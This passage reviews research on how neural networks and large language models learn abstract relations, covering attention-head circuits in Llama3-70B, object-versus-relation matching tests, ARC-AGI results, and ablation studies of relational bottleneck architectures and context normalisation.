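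Large language models get similar practice without a separate procedure. They train by predicting the next token, and many texts contain a pattern that starts early and continues later. Griffiths and colleagues regard the resulting ability to learn from examples in a prompt as a form of meta-learning. When a model learns this way, its weights stay fixed and the examples change only its internal activity.

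### Three kinds of attention head in Llama3-70B

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama3-70B solves the ABA problem. Llama3-70B is a transformer language model with 70 billion parameters and no module designed for relations. Each prompt contained two rows of three tokens, both following ABA or both following ABB, and then the first two tokens of a third row. The tokens were random, so the model could not rely on associations between words. The model completed the third row correctly in 95% of cases.

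The researchers proposed that three kinds of attention head do most of the work, in successive parts of the network. Take the prompt "cat, dog, cat; sun, pen, sun; plane, car, ?":

| Kind of head | Layers | What it does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Compares the last item of each complete row with the earlier items in that row | The last item repeats the first |
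| Symbolic induction | Middle | Continues the pattern found in the complete rows | The first item should come next |
| Retrieval | Late | Finds the token in that position in the unfinished row | Plane |

Ordinary induction heads find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. That would not help here, because "car" has not appeared before. Symbolic induction heads continue a sequence of roles rather than words. They are mostly different heads from the ordinary ones, since scores for the two functions were only weakly correlated across the model (0.13).

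To test the proposal, Yang and colleagues copied the output of individual heads from one prompt into another, a technique called activation patching. The following pair of prompts, shortened to one complete row each, shows the idea:

- **ABA:** cat, dog, cat; plane, car, ?
- **ABB:** dog, cat, cat; car, plane, ?

The right answer to both is "plane". In the ABA prompt it is the first item of its row, and in the ABB prompt it is the second. Suppose that the researchers run the ABA prompt but replace one head's output with its output from the ABB prompt. If that head carries only the word "plane", the answer should stay the same. If it carries the role "second item", the answer should change to "car". They measured the effect as

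effect = (score for "car" − score for "plane") after patching − the same difference before patching

Patching had large effects in early layers at the last item of each complete row, where the symbol abstraction heads should act, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, where the symbolic induction heads should act. To test the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts that had the same rule but swapped the two tokens in the unfinished row. Patching heads in later layers changed the answer.

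They also switched off heads one by one, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three kinds. When they started with the heads that had the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to do similar damage. Together, the tests show that these heads influence the answer and are necessary for this task.

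The symbol abstraction heads do roughly what the Abstractor is built to do. Their queries and keys compare the tokens, but their values appear to carry mainly a token's position within its row, which serves the same function as the Abstractor's learned symbols. The head can therefore produce nearly the same vector for "cat, dog, cat" and "sun, pen, sun", and this vector indicates a match with the first position.

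These heads do not completely separate roles from tokens. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts and found that the outputs were similar mainly when the roles matched, but still retained some information about the particular tokens. The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others. A strict relational bottleneck prevents much of this leakage by design.

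The circuit is also not evidence that training alone can produce relations in any network, because a transformer already compares items with inner products and keeps the keys it searches with separate from the values it retrieves. Yang and colleagues note that both properties may have helped the circuit form. Their causal tests cover one model and two simple rules, with 20 prompts for patching and another 20 for removing heads. Griffiths and colleagues caution that circuits of this kind often break when the wording changes slightly.

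### Symbols in the problem and in the network

In the 1990s, Marcus argued that networks need something like variables to learn a relation such as identity. Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads in Llama3-70B partly support this claim, because they work somewhat like variables, but also count against the claim that designers have to build variables in.

Griffiths and colleagues place more weight on the second. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and how it solves it. The rule "the third item equals the first" describes the ABA problem exactly, but a network may only approximate that rule, through processes that do not manipulate symbols. People may do the same. The researchers think the human ability to combine ideas in new ways and learn quickly is much weaker evidence for symbols in the mind than it once was, because neural networks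 now show similar abilities.

Proponents of this view do not claim that networks match people in every respect. Large language models routinely train on trillions of tokens, whereas a person is estimated to learn from 10 million to 100 million words. Language models trained on amounts in the human range have much less impressive linguistic abilities. Changes in capitalisation or spelling can also alter a model's response in unexpected ways, including whether it responds safely to a dangerous request. People are inconsistent too, and let their knowledge of the world interfere with judgements of logical validity.

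Griffiths and colleagues also concede that the successful networks learned from data produced by symbolic systems, including language, computer code and mathematics. Varied data alone may therefore not be enough for networks to learn relations. Training on millions of programs gives a model many examples of how variables are used. Children also encounter symbolic systems, but not on that scale, and networks trained on only as much data as a child receives do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

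### Matching by object or by relation

A model that can use a relation may still rely on the objects when either could be used to answer. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues tested this in *Matching Object or Relation?* (October 2026), with models that accept both images and text. They showed each model two sample pictures with the same nonsense name, such as "XXX", and asked which of two further pictures was also an XXX.

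Suppose one sample has circles in the order small, large, small, and the other has triangles in the same order. One candidate continues the size pattern with new objects, green squares. The other reuses circles and triangles from the samples but breaks the pattern. Neither choice is strictly wrong, so the researchers report how often a model chose the relation. Young children tend to choose by object and shift towards the relation as they grow older.

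The 729 problems were built from patterns of colour and size. Each model received every problem twice, with the candidates once in each order, so a bias towards answering "A" could not affect the result. The table shows the percentage of times selected models chose the relation. For the last column, the models were prompted to reason step by step in writing before answering.

| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
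|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-4 E2B (smallest) | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 74.3 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-4 31B (largest) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3 1B (smallest) | 50.1 | 48.5 |
| InternVL3 8B | 28.9 | 51.7 |
| InternVL3 38B (largest) | 100.0 | 98.8 |

When answering directly, the leading commercial models chose the relation between 32% and 100% of the time. Larger models generally chose it more often, but the rate did not always rise steadily with size. The smallest InternVL3 model had no preference, the 8-billion-parameter model usually chose by object, and the largest always chose the relation. In the Qwen3.5 family, the rate rose from 50% to 89%, then fell to 86% in the largest model.

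How often models chose the relation depended on its form. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 99% of the time when the pattern lay only in size, but 63% of the time when it lay only in colour. This difference disappeared when the model reasoned in writing. GPT-5.4 was perfect on the main problems but chose the relation only 82.5% of the time in a harder version based on equal numbers, so a model that scores perfectly on one relation may not do so on another.

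Minegishi and colleagues also varied the colour and size of each object slightly to imitate the irregularity of real images. Under the strongest variation, Gemma-4 E4B fell from about 75% to 50%, while the larger Gemma-4 26B fell from about 100% to 92%. Some of this loss comes from ambiguous colours rather than faulty reasoning, because the strongest colour changes could make a green object look almost yellow. The size changes also lowered the rates, and they are a fairer test because small, medium and large objects remained distinct.

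The models' early layers grouped the four pictures by their objects. In models that usually chose the relation, later layers grouped them by pattern. This change happened about 45% of the way through the layers of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and about 30% of the way through those of the 9-billion-parameter one. It did not happen in the smallest Qwen3.5 model. Patching individual heads in Gemma-4 26B showed that a few heads produced most of the effect. One strong head favoured the object, and a later one favoured the relation.

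When the researchers switched off the three strongest relational heads in Gemma-4 26B, its direct answers fell to chance. With those heads still off, it chose the relation 100% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. Writing out the pattern evidently let it reach the answer another way. It is therefore hard to infer from a high score alone that a model represents relations the way Llama3-70B appears to.

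### Altered alphabets and the ARC-AGI tests

With such large training sets, outsiders often cannot tell whether a model was trained on a test problem or something close to it. One response is to alter familiar problems. In a letter-string analogy, for example, the solver might see "a b c" change to "a b d" and have to apply the same change to other letters. An altered version uses an invented alphabet, perhaps one in which "m" follows "a", so that memorised alphabetical order no longer helps.

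In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported that the accuracy of GPT models fell sharply on such variants, while people's accuracy remained high. Webb and two colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve them when able to write and run code, which helped it count positions in the new alphabet. Both results come from models that are now several generations old, so they do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

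Recent evidence is much better for ARC-AGI, a series of tests designed by François Chollet. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, explain that every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects and counting. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two ordinary people.

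ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, lists these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
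| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |

In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and 54% when extra software repeatedly checked and improved its answers. General models have since nearly solved both grid tests, which involve far more varied rules than "same" or ABA.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the testing set-up. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6. A low score can therefore reflect lost memory as well as weak reasoning.

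GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize also found that it described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. So a general network produced explicit symbols as part of its reasoning, although this does not show whether its internal processes are symbolic.

Leaked puzzles could account for some of the success. Chollet and colleagues note that the semi-private puzzles used to score commercial models have passed through the developers' systems, which creates some risk that they have entered training data. In a separate contest with fully private puzzles, the winning system scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A system can therefore score highly without leaked puzzles, but the contest systems are built for these puzzles,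 so their results do not rule out that leakage raised the scores of general models.

A subtler objection applies even if no puzzle has leaked. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI systems reason well mainly where their training data cover the subject and they can check their answers. If so, a model may do well on a new puzzle because it has learned a lot about similar puzzles. They also argued that people's reasoning depends less on prior knowledge.

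Some ARC-AGI puzzles can be solved without large-scale pretraining, however. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights and trains on a single puzzle at a time. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

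## Which design choices produce success on new objects

Unlike a transformer, the ESBN and CoRelNet withhold the objects' features from the later stages, compare embeddings with a symmetric inner product, and have their own mechanisms for turning comparisons into an answer. They also rely on context normalisation, which the researchers gave to the rival networks too. A high score on held-out objects does not show which of these design choices mattered. Ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a network and retrain it, can help.

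### Removing one part at a time

In *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, Kerg and colleagues ran three ablations on the four standard tasks. They used the ESBN, CoRelNet and a version of CoRelNet with a small transformer as its decoder, and trained each network ten times.

In the first test, the decoder received the objects' embeddings as well as the relation scores. It still had all the information it needed for the right rule, but it could now also fit the training problems by learning about particular characters. Average accuracy on held-out characters fell, with the smallest drop on the distribution-of-three task.

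Next they replaced the inner product x · y with (W₁x) · (W₂y), where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. This version can do everything the original can, since training could make the two matrices equal. But training did not make them equal, and accuracy on held-out characters fell again.

This may be because training constrains only a small part of the new score. That score equals xᵀMy, where M combines the two matrices. With 128-dimensional embeddings, M has 16,384 entries. If the embeddings are fixed, five training characters make 25 ordered pairs, so training constrains at most 25 combinations of those entries. For a new character r, the score rᵀMr depends largely on combinations that training did not constrain. With the ordinary inner product, the score r · r is the squared length of r, so it is positive for any character.

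Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023) report a similar comparison in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*. Their network, OCRA, finds the objects in an image, compares every pair with an inner product, and passes the results to a transformer along with the objects' positions. They varied how the network related two objects, training it on five characters and testing it on the other 95. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

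| What the transformer receives | Match-to-sample | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product of each pair (full model) | 85.3 | 92.8 |
| The objects themselves, with no pairwise step | 74.8 | 81.2 |
| Output of an MLP applied to each pair | 63.6 | 76.6 |
| Outer product of each pair, then a learned linear layer | 62.8 | 69.6 |
| One number from a learned linear layer applied to each pair | 50.7 | 48.1 |
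| Chance | 50 | 25 |

The linear layer did worst, but it is a poor control because it cannot represent "same". It adds a weighted sum of one object's features to a weighted sum of the other's. Its scores for P,P and Q,Q therefore always have the same total as its scores for P,Q and Q,P, so it cannot score both matching pairs above both non-matching pairs. The result shows that reducing each pair to one number is not enough, but the comparison overstates how much the inner product adds.

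The outer product is a fairer control. It multiplies every component of one vector by every component of the other, and the sum of its diagonal entries is the inner product, so a linear layer could recover the inner product exactly. Trained on only five characters, the network with the outer product scored about 23 points below the full model on both tasks. As in the asymmetric test, the more flexible comparison generalised worse than the more restricted one, even though it could also represent the right solution.

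Giving the transformer the objects directly, with no pairwise comparison step, lowered the score by only 11 or 12 points. Each of the learned comparisons lowered it more, so including a learned pairwise step can be worse than leaving it out.

*Slot Abstractors* (2024) reports a larger effect in a design based on the Abstractor. Removing the bottleneck by replacing relational cross-attention with ordinary cross-attention, which passes on object features, lowered accuracy on all four tasks, by as much as 52%. Starting the relation embeddings from learned parameters also lowered accuracy, by as much as 40%, on every task except identity rules.

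### An encoder with random weights

For the third ablation, Kerg and colleagues kept the encoder's random starting weights fixed throughout training. The three networks still generalised well to held-out characters. Webb, Sinha and Cohen had already found this with the ESBN, using an even simpler encoder, a single untrained layer in which each of 128 units takes a random weighted sum of the image's 1,024 pixels and replaces negative results with zero.

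| Task | Training characters | ESBN, trained encoder | ESBN, random encoder | Transformer, trained encoder | Transformer, random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 50.6 |
| Relational match-to-sample | 5 | 95.0 | 93.8 | 79.8 | 46.8 |
| Distribution-of-three | 5 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 32.1 | 26.9 |
| Identity rules | 5 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 67.1 | 27.5 |

A random encoder is enough because these tasks require very little from it. It always gives identical images identical vectors, and it almost never gives two different characters the same vector of 128 numbers. The inner product then compares the vectors without any training, so only the later stage has to learn.

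Different characters can still have similar embeddings, as in the earlier AEA example. This encoder never produces negative numbers, so the inner product of any two embeddings is zero or more. Characters also share a lot of blank background, which makes their embeddings more alike. Context normalisation subtracts what the objects in a problem have in common, and both teams used it in these tests. The result therefore reflects both the inner product and the normalisation.

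The transformer needed a trained encoder even for familiar characters. On identity rules with no characters held out, it scored 98.3% with a trained encoder and 47.8% with a random one.

An untrained encoder has an obvious limit. It cannot learn to ignore anything, so it does poorly once the objects have irrelevant background colours.

### Whether the network learned "same" or received it

These results support the objection that, in bottleneck models, the designer supplies the relation "same" and the network does not learn it. If the encoder is random and the inner product is fixed, the network gives identical pictures a high score before any training. On same/different, it only has to learn which scores go with which answer.

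Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks Need Inductive Bias to Learn Equality Relations*, trained small networks to decide whether two strings of binary digits were equal. They then added one fixed unit for each position, which computed |x − y|, the absolute difference between the two digits there. The plain networks scored between 37% and 75% on new pairs, depending on string length. With these units in the hidden layer, the networks scored 100% at every length.

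Seeing the individual strings during training did not help the plain network. It scored 52% in one test with ten-digit strings, even though every string in the test pairs had already appeared in both positions in unequal training pairs.

Nor was the problem that a plain network cannot represent equality. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) gives an explicit solution with one hidden layer. One way to build such a solution is to note that

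|x − y| = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

Each term on the right is an ordinary hidden unit, so two ordinary units can compute the same thing as one of Weyde and Kopparti's units. Strings of five digits need ten ordinary units, which is how many the plain network had. That network could have represented equality perfectly, but after training it scored 37%.

Webb and colleagues agree that the inner product is "inherently relational". They regard this as its purpose, since it separates extracting features from comparing them. A useful bias should reduce what the network has to learn. They add that the method also extends beyond sameness, because inner products with separate encoders for the two objects can approximate any relation between them.

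The first part of this reply is convincing if the aim is a network that works. The second is weaker because separate encoders make the comparison asymmetric, and Kerg and colleagues found that an asymmetric comparison generalised worse on these tasks. The more relations the comparison can represent, the less it favours "same". Weyde and Kopparti found a related limit when they tested networks on whether one three-digit string was the reverse of the other. Their units compare digits in matching positions, which is the wrong comparison for this task, and adding them raised accuracy only from 50% to 58%. The units did help with two other tasks, including one that depended only on the sum of the digits.

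Even if the objection holds, the decoder in match-to-sample and identity-rule tasks must still learn how to combine several "same" judgements into a rule. Results on the Relational Games suggest that the bottleneck helps most when matches must be combined in this way. In Kerg and colleagues' tests on hexominoes, a transformer scored 96.3% on "same" and CoRelNet 94.7%, so the bottleneck gave no advantage. On row matching, where the network must compare the patterns of two rows, the transformer scored 50.3% and CoRelNet 97.7%. That gap may be partly because the transformer never learned the game at all, since training lasted only 2,500 updates.

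### How context normalisation works

All of Kerg and colleagues' models used context normalisation, so their ablations cannot show how much it contributes. The method comes from Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*. It takes one component of the embedding at a time and looks at its values for all the objects in a single problem. It subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

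new value = γ × (old value − μ) / σ + β

The network learns γ and β, which start at 1 and 0. A small constant inside σ prevents division by zero.

Suppose one component encodes size, and three objects have sizes 3, 5 and 3. The formula turns these into about −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71. Sizes of 30, 50 and 30 give the same three numbers, and so do 103, 105 and 103. The network loses the absolute sizes but keeps information about how the objects compare with one another.

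Among other common forms of normalisation, batch normalisation averages each component over many unrelated problems, and layer normalisation averages over all the components of a single vector. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues compared them on visual analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", with seven possible answers. They trained on small, dim squares in one corner of the image and tested on squares that were progressively larger, brighter and further away. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where chance is about 14.

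| Normalisation | Training range | Nearest new range | Farthest new range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 99.1 | 77.0 | 61.6 |
| Context, with groups that straddle two problems | 55.3 | 41.5 | 31.6 |
| Batch | 99.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| Layer (applied to the embeddings) | 99.0 | 25.2 | 17.2 |
| None | 94.8 | 23.9 | 16.7 |

The second row comes from a control in which the researchers normalised groups of five objects, although each problem had four. The method works well only when the designer correctly specifies which objects belong together, which is another built-in assumption. The ESBN experiments also use this assumption, because Webb, Sinha and Cohen normalised each pair separately in match-to-sample.

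With only two objects, normalisation has a stronger effect. It almost computes "same" before the network compares anything. In each component, the mean is halfway between the two values, and each value lies one standard deviation from it. One value therefore becomes +1 and the other −1, unless they are equal, in which case both become 0. Before the network adjusts γ and β, two identical pictures turn into vectors of zeros, while two different pictures turn into vectors made mostly of +1s and −1s.

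### Dividing the credit between normalisation and the bottleneck

Webb, Sinha and Cohen trained each of their networks with and without context normalisation. The table shows percentage accuracy with 95 characters held out, first without normalisation and then with it.

| Task | ESBN | Transformer | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 49.8 → 100.0 | 73.7 → 100.0 | 50.5 → 99.9 |
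| Relational match-to-sample | 51.0 → 95.0 | 49.9 → 79.8 | 50.0 → 79.6 |
| Distribution-of-three | 62.0 → 99.7 | 28.0 → 32.1 | 25.2 → 26.5 |
| Identity rules | 95.2 → 99.2 | 38.6 → 67.1 | 25.4 → 41.4 |

On the same/different task, normalisation explains nearly all of the relation network's success. Without it, the network scored above 98% when trained on at least 50 characters but was at chance with five, whereas five were enough once normalisation was added. This fits the two-object calculation, since after normalisation a pair of identical new characters looks the same as a pair of identical old ones. But normalisation lowered the score of PrediNet, the network that Shanahan and colleagues introduced with the Relational Games, from 90.0% to 67.2% on this task.

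The ESBN scored 50% on same/different for a different reason. Without normalisation, it scored 50% even when no characters were held out, so it had failed to learn the task. Webb, Sinha and Cohen lowered its learning rate but did no further tuning, and they say longer training might have helped.

The likely cause is the confidence value, which the ESBN uses to measure how good a match is. When the researchers removed it and kept the normalisation, the ESBN again scored 50% on same/different, but its scores on the other three tasks barely changed. Without normalisation, the inner products may all be so large that the confidence value is close to 1 for every pair, which would make it useless. A version without confidence values, but with one learned entry already in memory, scored 100%. The 50% is therefore weak evidence about whether a bottleneck needs normalisation, because it results from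 a quirk of the ESBN's memory.

The identity rules task gives the clearest evidence that the bottleneck helps. The ESBN, which has the bottleneck, scored 95.2% without normalisation, while the transformer scored 67.1% with it. In the distribution-of-three task, the bottleneck and normalisation seem to work together. Normalisation added 38 points to the ESBN's score and 4 to the transformer's.

These comparisons still do not isolate the effect of the bottleneck. The ESBN and the transformer also differ in their memory and controller, and some of the low scores reflect poor training. For example, the transformer without normalisation scored only 75.5% on identity rules even with familiar characters. The bottleneck's share of the gain also depends on the task. It is close to zero for same/different with five characters and large for identity rules.

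### New patterns depend on the decoder

Unlike new patterns, new objects can give the decoder a relation matrix like those it was trained on. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains this difference with a general rule that where a network will fail outside its training distribution depends on which quantities pass through a component fitted to data, not on whether the network contains such a component. In CoRelNet with a random encoder, the objects' features reach the relation matrix without passing through any fitted weights, except perhaps those of the normalisation. The pattern in the matrix then passes through the decoder, a fitted MLP.

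By this rule, success on new patterns should depend on the training patterns. Tests of unseen relations by Kerg and colleagues support this. CoRelNet's accuracy on rows of four was near-perfect but dropped when both ABAA and ABAB were missing from training. The other models also lost accuracy, and CoRelNet still beat the ESBN and the transformer on every such test. Networks with random encoders often succeeded on unseen relations too, so the encoder was not responsible for success on new patterns either.

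The drop may occur because ABAA and ABAB are the only patterns, among rows with at most two different objects, in which the third item matches the first but the second does not. In AAAA and AAAB, for example, the first three items all match. If only one of the two patterns is missing, the other still provides this combination of scores, but if both are missing, the decoder never receives it. Kerg and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their test rows may not have required that particular match.

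### An experiment that would separate the causes

Existing studies usually change one part of a network and leave the rest in place. This can mislead when two parts do the same job, or when one works only in the presence of the other. A better experiment would start with a single network and vary the following choices in every combination:

- whether the decoder receives the objects' features as well as the relation scores;
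- whether the comparison is a symmetric inner product, an asymmetric one or an MLP;
- whether the network uses context normalisation;
- whether the encoder is random or trained.

That makes 24 networks. With training sets of 5, 15, 50 and 100 characters and ten runs of each, every task would need 960 runs. This is feasible, since Kerg and colleagues' experiments took a few hours each on one graphics processor. Networks trained on all 100 characters would be tested on familiar characters, so researchers could identify any that cannlearn the task at all, as the ESBN could not learn same/different. They would need to tune the learning rate separately for each design before attributing a low score to poor generalisation.

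The number of characters should also vary independently of the number of problems. In the ESBN study, cutting the training characters to five also meant far fewer training problems in three of the four tasks. In their work on language models, Li and Webb vary the number of training examples (200 to 200,000) separately from the vocabulary size (50 to 10,000 tokens).

Finally, the tasks should include a relation that is not built into the inner product, such as "one picture is the mirror image of the other". A random encoder should fail on this relation because it does not generally give mirror images similar vectors. If a bottleneck with a trained encoder still beat the other designs on held-out characters, the bottleneck would be helping the network learn a relation. If its advantage disappeared, most of the earlier gain probably came from having "same" built in.

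## What is lost when object features are withheld

A relational bottleneck helps when the features it discards are irrelevant to the answer. Some problems depend on those features, and others require the network to use one kind of similarity while ignoring another. Results on the Relational Games show both the benefits and the drawbacks of a strict bottleneck.

### Opposite results on two games

In *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, Kerg and colleagues trained networks on pentominoes and tested them on hexominoes. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

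| Game | Chance | CoRelNet | ESBN | Transformer | Relation network | PrediNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 50 | 94.7 | 60.9 | 96.3 | 92.9 | 99.1 |
| Between | 50 | 96.6 | 79.5 | 90.9 | 73.6 | 94.4 |
| Occurs | 50 | 96.2 | 74.3 | 95.9 | 71.2 | 92.9 |
| Xoccurs | 50 | 92.2 | 63.0 | 75.1 | 65.7 | 67.2 |
| Row matching | 50 | 97.7 | 81.1 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.3 |
| Left-of | 50 | 99.2 | 49.9 | 96.0 | 51.0 | 94.9 |
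| Colour/shape | 25 | 47.2 | 31.2 | 89.1 | 77.5 | 74.9 |

The networks that did best on row matching did worst on colour/shape. Of the nine networks Kerg and colleagues tested, three base their answers only on similarity scores: CoRelNet, a version of it with a transformer decoder, and the ESBN. These three scored between 81% and 98% on row matching, while the other six stayed at chance. On colour/shape, the three scored between 31% and 50%, and the other six between 75% and 89%.

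Colour/shape is still a purely relational task under Webb and colleagues' definition, because two comparisons, one of colour and one of shape, are enough to answer it. CoRelNet therefore failed because it passes on only one comparison for each pair, not because the task needs the objects' own features.

### One score for two attributes

Suppose the first two components of an embedding encode colour, with (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue, and the last two encode shape in the same way. A red T is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and a red V is (1, 0, 0, 1). Their inner product is 1 because their colours match. The inner product of a red T and a blue T is also 1, because their shapes match.

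| Pair | From colour | From shape | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red T, red T | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red T, red V | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red T, blue T | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red T, blue V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CoRelNet's decoder receives only the inner products, so it cannot tell the second pair from the third. If the four answers are equally common, the best it can score in this example is 75%, by guessing between the two answers for those pairs. A network that recognised only identical pairs and guessed among the other three answers would score 50%. The two versions of CoRelNet scored 47.2% and 49.6%.

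An encoder could in principle break the tie by giving colour more weight. If the colour components were twice as large, a colour match would add 4 and a shape match 1, so the four pairs would score 5, 4, 1 and 0. But real colours and shapes vary by degrees, so two similar shades might score nearly as high as two identical ones, and the ranges for different answers would then overlap. The weighting would also have to work for shapes the encoder had never seen. Training did not produce such an encoder in these tests.

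### Background colours that should not count

The same problem arises when one attribute is irrelevant. Kerg and colleagues gave each character in the four standard tasks a background colour and made the right answer depend only on shape. Two Ps on different backgrounds should count as the same, and a P and a Q on a shared background as different. If the embedding gives equal weight to shape and background, both pairs get the same score.

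A random encoder had been good enough for plain characters, but it did poorly on these tasks because two copies of P on different backgrounds are no longer identical images.

Training the encoder helped less than one might expect, and the encoder still did not reliably filter out the background. It has to do this for new characters as well as those seen in training, and weights that learn to cancel a red background behind P may not cancel it behind R.

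Kerg and colleagues then added L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training error:

penalty = λ × (sum of the absolute values of the embedding's components)

Every non-zero component now adds a penalty, so the encoder tends to keep only those that help with the answer. The networks often did well with this penalty, but it had to be strong, with λ set to 5 for match-to-sample and 1 for the other tasks.

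In another version of same/different, the networks received the shapes and colours as separate images, in the order shape, colour, shape, colour. CoRelNet stayed close to perfect even with only two shapes in training and 98 in the test, while the ESBN and the transformer got worse as the number of training shapes fell. In this version, one entry of the relation matrix compares the two shapes and another compares the two colours. The decoder can learn to use the first and ignore the second, which works for any shape. The colours were the same in training and testing, so this version did not test unfamiliar distractors.

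### Several comparisons for each pair

Separate images are rarely available, but a network can make separate comparisons itself. It applies several pairs of learned matrices to the embeddings and takes an inner product for each:

rₖ(x, y) = (Aₖx) · (Bₖy)

In the example with red and blue letters, A₁ and B₁ could keep only the colour components, and A₂ and B₂ only the shape components. The red T and red V would then score (1, 0), and the red T and blue T would score (0, 1). The decoder could distinguish all four kinds of pair, still without receiving any embeddings. The Abstractor of Altabaa and colleagues can make the same distinctions by using multiple heads.

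The designer can also let Aₖ and Bₖ differ, which makes each comparison asymmetric. Adding comparisons affects generalisation differently from making each one more flexible.

### Relational convolutions

Row matching requires a network to compare relations, since it must find the patterns in the top and bottom rows and check whether they agree. CoRelNet leaves all of this to its decoder. In 2023, Altabaa and Lafferty built a network that does it in stages, using what they call relational convolutions.

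The network first computes several scores for every pair of objects, which gives a stack of relation matrices, R. It then takes a small group of objects, such as the three in a row, and compares their part of the stack with a learned template f, called a graphlet filter:

match = Σᵢ,ⱼ,ₖ R[i, j, k] × f[i, j, k]

Here i and j index the objects in the group, and k indexes the kinds of comparison. For example, suppose there is a single kind of comparison, which gives 1 for identical objects and 0 for different ones, and the filter has +1 in the entry for the first and third objects, −1 in the entry for the first and second, and 0 elsewhere. The row ABA gives 1 − 0 = 1, AAB gives 0 − 1 = −1, and AAA, ABB and ABC all give 0. A few more filters would distinguish those three.

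Each group then has a short vector describing its pattern. A second layer can treat these vectors as objects and compare them, so two rows with the same pattern count as "same" whatever shapes they contain. In their main tests on the games, Altabaa and Lafferty used one layer and all 84 possible groups of three cells, and a final MLP combined the results.

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of objects, so one version of the model learns which groups to use. On row matching, a two-layer network with eight learned groups came to ignore the empty middle row. One of its groups covered the top row and another covered the bottom row. The network learned the task only with an extra penalty that pushed each group towards a definite choice of objects.

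### Striped squares without context normalisation

Altabaa and Lafferty left out context normalisation in these tests because, in small groups, it already encodes which objects match. The table shows percentage accuracy on hexominoes and then on striped squares, after training on pentominoes. The striped squares look much less like the training shapes than the hexominoes do.

| Game | CoRelNet | Relational convolutions | Transformer |
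|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 98.8 → 72.4 | 98.9 → 97.4 | 99.7 → 99.3 |
| Between | 99.5 → 58.2 | 99.1 → 98.8 | 98.6 → 96.1 |
| Occurs | 99.2 → 51.8 | 98.0 → 88.0 | 88.1 → 72.4 |
| Xoccurs | 98.0 → 60.6 | 96.7 → 94.6 | 86.7 → 75.3 |
| Row matching | 94.2 → 58.1 | 96.1 → 87.0 | 62.7 → 59.1 |

With context normalisation, CoRelNet had scored between 84% and 95% on the striped versions of these five games. The two studies trained their networks differently, but the size of the gap suggests that much of CoRelNet's success on visually different objects came from the normalisation.

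Relational convolutions held up far better without it. The experiment does not show exactly why, since this network differs from CoRelNet in several ways: it makes 16 comparisons per pair instead of one, applies no softmax to the scores, and uses filters. A bottleneck was not always the best choice. An ordinary convolutional network that received the whole picture scored 95.3% on the striped version of "occurs", ahead of relational convolutions, but it stayed at chance on row matching.

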